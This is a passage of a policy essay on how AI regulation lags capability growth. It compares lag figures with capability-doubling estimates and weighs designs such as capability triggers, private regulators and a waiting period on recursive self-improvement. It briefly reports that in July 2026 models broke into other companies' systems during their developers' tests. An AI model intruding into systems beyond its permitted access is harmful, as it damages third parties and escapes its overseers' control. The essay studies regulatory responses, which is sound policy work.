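Capability then grows by a factor of 2 raised to that number.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then found the length of task at which AI agents succeeded half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a widely used estimate. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, enough for about 5.6 doublings (39 ÷ 7), or a roughly 48-fold increase. At that rate, if a model could manage one-minute tasks when the Commission made its proposal, the models of August 2024 could manage tasks of about 48 minutes.

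More recent measurements show faster progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research, compared with human experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At this rate, if a law took 39 months, efficiency would double 13 times, a factor of 8,192.

| Lag | Months | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3 months |
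|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures, draft to force | 4.1 | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
| Digital Omnibus, proposal to force | 8.2 | 2.3 times | 6.7 times |
| AI Act, proposal to force | 39 | 48 times | 8,192 times |

The bottom right-hand figure should not be taken literally, because it extends a trend measured over less than a year across more than three years, and the two doubling times describe different skills. It also did not apply to the AI Act's own negotiations, which ended before the measurements began. The table does show how sensitive the result is to the length of the lag. At the seven-month rate, halving the lag from 39 months to 19.5 would cut growth from 48-fold to about 7-fold.

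A law does not become outdated in proportion to how much models improve. The requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine works as well for a strong chatbot as for a weak one. A rule that depends on what models can do becomes outdated much faster. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that lawmakers chose in 2023 to cover the very largest models of the time. As developers spend more on training, more models exceed it, and better methods let smaller models do what only large ones could do before.

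## Whether AI regulation can keep pace: arguments and proposed designs

The AI Act entered into force 39 months after it was proposed, and AI kept improving in the meantime. Few people who write about regulation dispute this, but they disagree on how governments should respond. Some would rely on guidelines because laws arrive too late, while others think early laws do more damage than late ones. Some blame governments for neglecting their own institutions. Others think AI is dangerous enough that rules must be in place before it causes harm.

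### Guidelines while the law catches up

Marchant claims only that soft law is available, not that it is good. A statute would be easier to enforce, but if it is ten years away, the choice today is between a guideline and nothing. In his Carnegie Council article, he adds that guidelines can apply across national borders and that people can drop those that fail. Some guidelines also gain force over time, because courts can hold a company liable for damage it caused by ignoring principles its industry had accepted, and insurers can refuse to cover the company.

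Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI soft law programmes and assessed them against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. The more effective programmes had credible indirect penalties and were regarded as legitimate.

Biologists whom their colleagues respected asked for the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, and anybody who ignored it would have risked their reputation and perhaps their grants. The code of conduct that platforms signed in Germany in 2015 had no real penalty, and Twitter largely ignored it.

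Marchant suggests that voluntary guidelines could be harder to sustain for AI, because companies follow guidelines more willingly when these help the companies' products work together or improve their reputation than when they reduce profits. The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments delayed biologists by seven months, whereas an AI company that held back its best model could lose its customers to a rival.

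Guidelines can also delay the law they are supposed to precede. American officials relied on voluntary DNA screening and took almost twenty years to introduce the funding condition that their advisers recommended in 2006. Soft law seems quick to revise only when the people who run it use it every day, as the DNA companies did and HHS did not.

### The value of waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the think tank AEI, Will Rinehart (2025) uses an idea from finance to defend delaying regulation. A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A government that has not yet regulated holds such an option and gives up part of it by acting. The option is worth most when nobody knows much about the technology.

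The argument depends on how much harm would happen while a government waits to learn more, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a rule costs 10 units to impose and would prevent 30 units of harm if a danger is real, and the chance that it is real is one in two. Acting now is worth 5 units on average (half of 30, minus 10). A government that waits a year and learns the truth imposes the rule only if the danger is real. If no harm happens in that year, waiting is worth 10 units on average, which is half of (30 − 10). If a third of the harm happens in that year, waiting is worth 5, which is half of (20 − 10) and the same as acting now. If more than a third happens, acting now is better.

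The case for waiting holds only if little harm happens in the meantime and the wait produces an answer. The history supports Rinehart on the harm early mistakes can do. Officials applied the munitions list to encryption immediately, spent more than twenty years loosening the controls, and left behind weak modes that attackers exploited in 2015. But waiting did not always produce an answer. Paediatricians warned about teenagers and social media in 2011, and researchers were still arguing about the evidence when Australia set its age limit.

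Rinehart also thinks that much of the necessary law already exists. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and court decisions on discrimination. Italy's action on ChatGPT and the Waymo recall support this view, although in both cases officials could address only the part of the problem within their powers. On existential risks, he argues that detection is more important than prevention. Relying on detection works only if a danger has early signs and somebody is looking for them.

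Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes much the same reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected serious risks but couldn't tell what form they would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and report incidents. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and worried that the government's first steps were at least a year behind. If he is right about the delay, the option to regulate later was valuable, but governments were late to use it.

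Amodei's change of mind is not neutral evidence, because his company would be subject to the rules. Rinehart argues that firms often ask for regulation to reduce their own legal risk, and gives Meta's support for a federal law on children's apps as an example.

### Slowness as a choice

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares the gaps in American technology law to "technical debt", the programmers' term for hasty code that makes later changes harder. It argues that the government relies on statutes written for other industries and never regulated the data brokers, cloud providers and app stores on which AI companies now depend. The paper calls on Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing, protect data and encourage competition.

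Their newest example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. This was fast, but the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

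Congress also gave up some of its own expertise. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) describes how lawmakers used to consult an in-house research body, the Office of Technology Assessment, about alarming new technologies until Newt Gingrich's Congress abolished it in 1995. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a faster remedy, a bipartisan commission like those Washington set up after the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. A commission can settle a question quickly, as Berg's did in 1974 after meeting for one day, but it can't make anyone act on the answer, as the advisory board on synthetic DNA discovered.

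The cryptography dispute and the 2012 law that kept the FAA from registering hobbyists' drones are good examples of regulatory debt. However, expert agencies can also be slow. The FAA is among the most expert agencies, yet its rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight is late. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration took an average of 12.5 years to issue its major rules. Congress would also have to create the new agency by statute, which is usually the slowest way to respond. The argument for doing it anyway is that Congress would go through this only once, and later officials could act under powers they already had, as the quickest regulators in the record did.

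That may become more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but it would still need President Trump's signature.

### Rules before the harm

Most of the rules in the five cases followed an incident or years of complaints. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that this order will not work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and the treaty banning them came 78 years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed the first use of nuclear weapons by 23 years. Governments learned from those uses, but if the first serious failure of a very capable AI could be catastrophic, they would need rules before anybody deployed it. They would have only the time between the first credible evidence of danger and deployment, which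 Dasdan conjectures will be shorter than those decades. Experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that is not an estimate of how much warning there would be.

Dasdan also thinks developers would find it hard to slow down together. A developer that holds back loses ground to its rivals, and one whose rivals race ahead has to follow, so each does better by accelerating whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan acknowledges that other researchers see a trust problem instead, in which each developer would prefer to slow down if it could be sure the others would too. Developers need a way to check on each other in either case, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties.

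In at least two of the five cases, governments or scientists acted before harm occurred. Biologists paused their riskiest experiments in 1974, and NIST published new encryption standards before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break the existing ones. Neither was a demanding test of acting early, because the danger from recombinant DNA proved tiny and companies could adopt the new encryption without giving up anything they wanted to sell.

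In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the pace, governments may have more time than the rapid improvement of models suggests. A hospital, for example, has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable before a better model changes how it treats patients.

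This is convincing for harms that reach people through organisations, such as biased hiring or lost jobs. It is less convincing for the intrusions of July 2026, when models broke into other companies' systems during their developers' tests, without any customer having to adopt them first. Dasdan's window may also close earlier than he supposes, because the intrusions show that a dangerous model can do damage before its developer releases it.

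### Five designs for a shorter lag

A government has to notice a danger, draft a rule, put the rule into force and revise it when the technology changes. Four of the designs below each speed up some part of this process, and the fifth slows the technology.

| Design | What it would speed up or slow down | Closest precedent in the five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Speeds up revising a rule | Partial: NIH could amend its Guidelines but had no timetable |
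| Licensed private regulators | Speeds up turning a goal into technical requirements | None |
| Continuous government measurement | Speeds up noticing a danger and drafting a rule | None, though NIST is due to start testing DNA screening |
| Capability triggers | Speeds up applying a rule to new models | Partial: the Digital Services Act has a trigger based on audience size |
| Legal speed limit | Slows down AI development | Partial: research pauses, none of them set by statute |

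### Scheduled review

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), published by George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing. An agency issues a rule with a review date and collects evidence on how the rule works. On that date, the agency has to keep, change or drop the rule. Without a review date, somebody first has to decide that an old rule deserves attention, and HHS went years without doing so for its DNA guidelines.

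A review date does not help a government issue its first rule sooner, and in the United States it may not do much to speed up the revision. A typical federal rule takes a year or two to get from draft to final version, so an agency that reviewed its AI rules every two years might never stop rewriting them. The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA avoids this by leaving the details to NIST.

The main objection to scheduled reviews is that they also create opportunities for lobbying. Companies won a postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties before they had begun complying with them, though their complaint about missing standards was fair. *Adaptive Regulation* warns of circumvention and backlash, and advises governments to prepare to cope with some harms as well as prevent them. Learning from experience also doesn't help with a disaster that could happen only once. For extreme risks, the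 paper recommends working through imagined scenarios in advance.

### Licensed private regulators

Legislators can demand that an AI system be fair or safe, but they rarely know how to test for it. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call this a technical deficit. Governments have mostly responded by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, which creates a democratic deficit because engineers employed by the companies decide what counts as discrimination. The standards don't contain much detail either. One from the International Organization for Standardization requires a business to write an AI policy and assess its impacts, but lets the business decide the substance. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen such standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

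One proposed design would divide regulation between the government and licensed private firms. The government sets an outcome, such as an acceptable accident rate for driverless cars, and private firms earn a licence by showing that their methods achieve it. AI companies must hire one of the licensed firms, which compete on price and the quality of their tools. A firm regulating banks, for example, could continuously sample the decisions of a bank's AI system. The government audits the firms and can revoke their licences. This would save time because a private regulator could change its tests within weeks, without a new law or a round of public comment.

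A company that chooses its own regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings failed. To guard against this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to set the outcomes and withdraw licences. But officials who can't assess the safety of an AI system will also struggle to judge its private regulator.

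A dispute over a similar idea shows how much the government's role matters. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees brokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump it was flawed. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA functions only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the SEC's supervision. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. But FINRA's part in the quick response to the flash crash suggests that private bodies can draft rules fast when a public agency has final approval.

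None of the five cases involved licensed private regulators. Illinois will soon provide a partial test of that approach, because it has passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors. California is preparing to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

### Continuous measurement

Clark and Jess Whittlestone had made a simpler proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure AI systems' abilities and effects continuously, not just after a scandal. Officials would run the same kinds of tests on successive systems and alert legislators to a jump in a dangerous ability, so that drafting could start before anybody was hurt. Most of the delay in the FAA's drone rules came before there was a public draft. Agencies don't spend all of that time learning,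 but a government that already had the measurements would have less to learn.

Private evaluators already do some of this work. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year as much as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. A government with a legal right to the data wouldn't need a company's permission.

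Measurement can't force a decision, however. The 2006 recommendation on DNA screening was clear without better data, but it failed for lack of action. None of the five cases includes continuous measurement by government, though the FAA's monthly counts of unconfirmed drone sightings may come closest.

### Rules that wait for a capability

Legislators can also pass rules in advance that take effect as soon as a model gains a specified dangerous ability. The political argument takes place early, when less money is at stake, and the remaining lag is the time it takes to test a model.

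Under Amodei's June proposal, a qualified outside tester would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. By November he also wanted the government to be able to stop a model from being trained, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026). Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward developers for making models safer.

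He compares this to the way the FAA certifies aircraft. It would replace regulatory lag with regulatory delay.

A trigger has to be based on something officials can measure reliably. The Commission could extend the Digital Services Act's strictest duties to ChatGPT because users can be counted. Danger is much harder to measure, and in 1976 NIH had to rate the risk of experiments by judgment.

An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also objects that a single model is the wrong thing to test. Developers now combine several models with other software, and a system's abilities depend on that "scaffolding" and on how much computing power it runs on. A model could pass its test in March and become dangerous in June because somebody connected it to better tools. Officials could test whole systems and repeat the tests, but they would lose some of the speed that made a trigger attractive.

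### A legal speed limit

All the designs so far assume that AI will keep improving at its own pace. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again. A developer that finished training a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one, and he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the model for safety and security work.

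*TasteVal* found that AI's efficiency at choosing experiments doubled every three months, a rate that can be used to estimate the effect on a slow government. The figures below assume that each doubling needs one new model and that all progress stops during the wait.

| Waiting period | Time per doubling | Growth while a government takes one year to act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 days | 16 times |
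| 14 days | 105 days | 11 times |
| 60 days | 151 days | 5 times |
| 90 days | 181 days | 4 times |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep using the previous model. Even under these generous assumptions, the 14-day version changes little.

The five cases include pauses but no speed limits, and pauses can last longer than planned. The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, and the White House suspended funding for some virus experiments until officials agreed on what should replace the suspension. A waiting period of fixed length avoids this problem because it ends without anyone having to agree.

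It would be hard to enforce, because a regulator can see a product launch but not whether engineers are using a new model to design its successor. Amodei's plan therefore also includes outside evaluators with the same access as an employee. Someone would also have to define "significantly more capable". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing AI would actually involve. He expects governments to attempt it soon anyway, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody prepares a better one.

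Competition is the most serious objection. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* earlier suggested voluntary speed limits inside AI companies, with an exception for any company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. In a close race, most companies could probably convince themselves that the exception applied. A law would remove that excuse for companies in one country, but not for developers abroad. Amodei himself puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most, according to Parekh.

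Anthropic's own choice suggests how strong the pressure is. Its chief executive recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the company adopted less than a quarter of that. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the shorter wait to investors and the race with other developers. The company describes its voluntary steps as experiments, so it can also shorten the wait further or abandon it.
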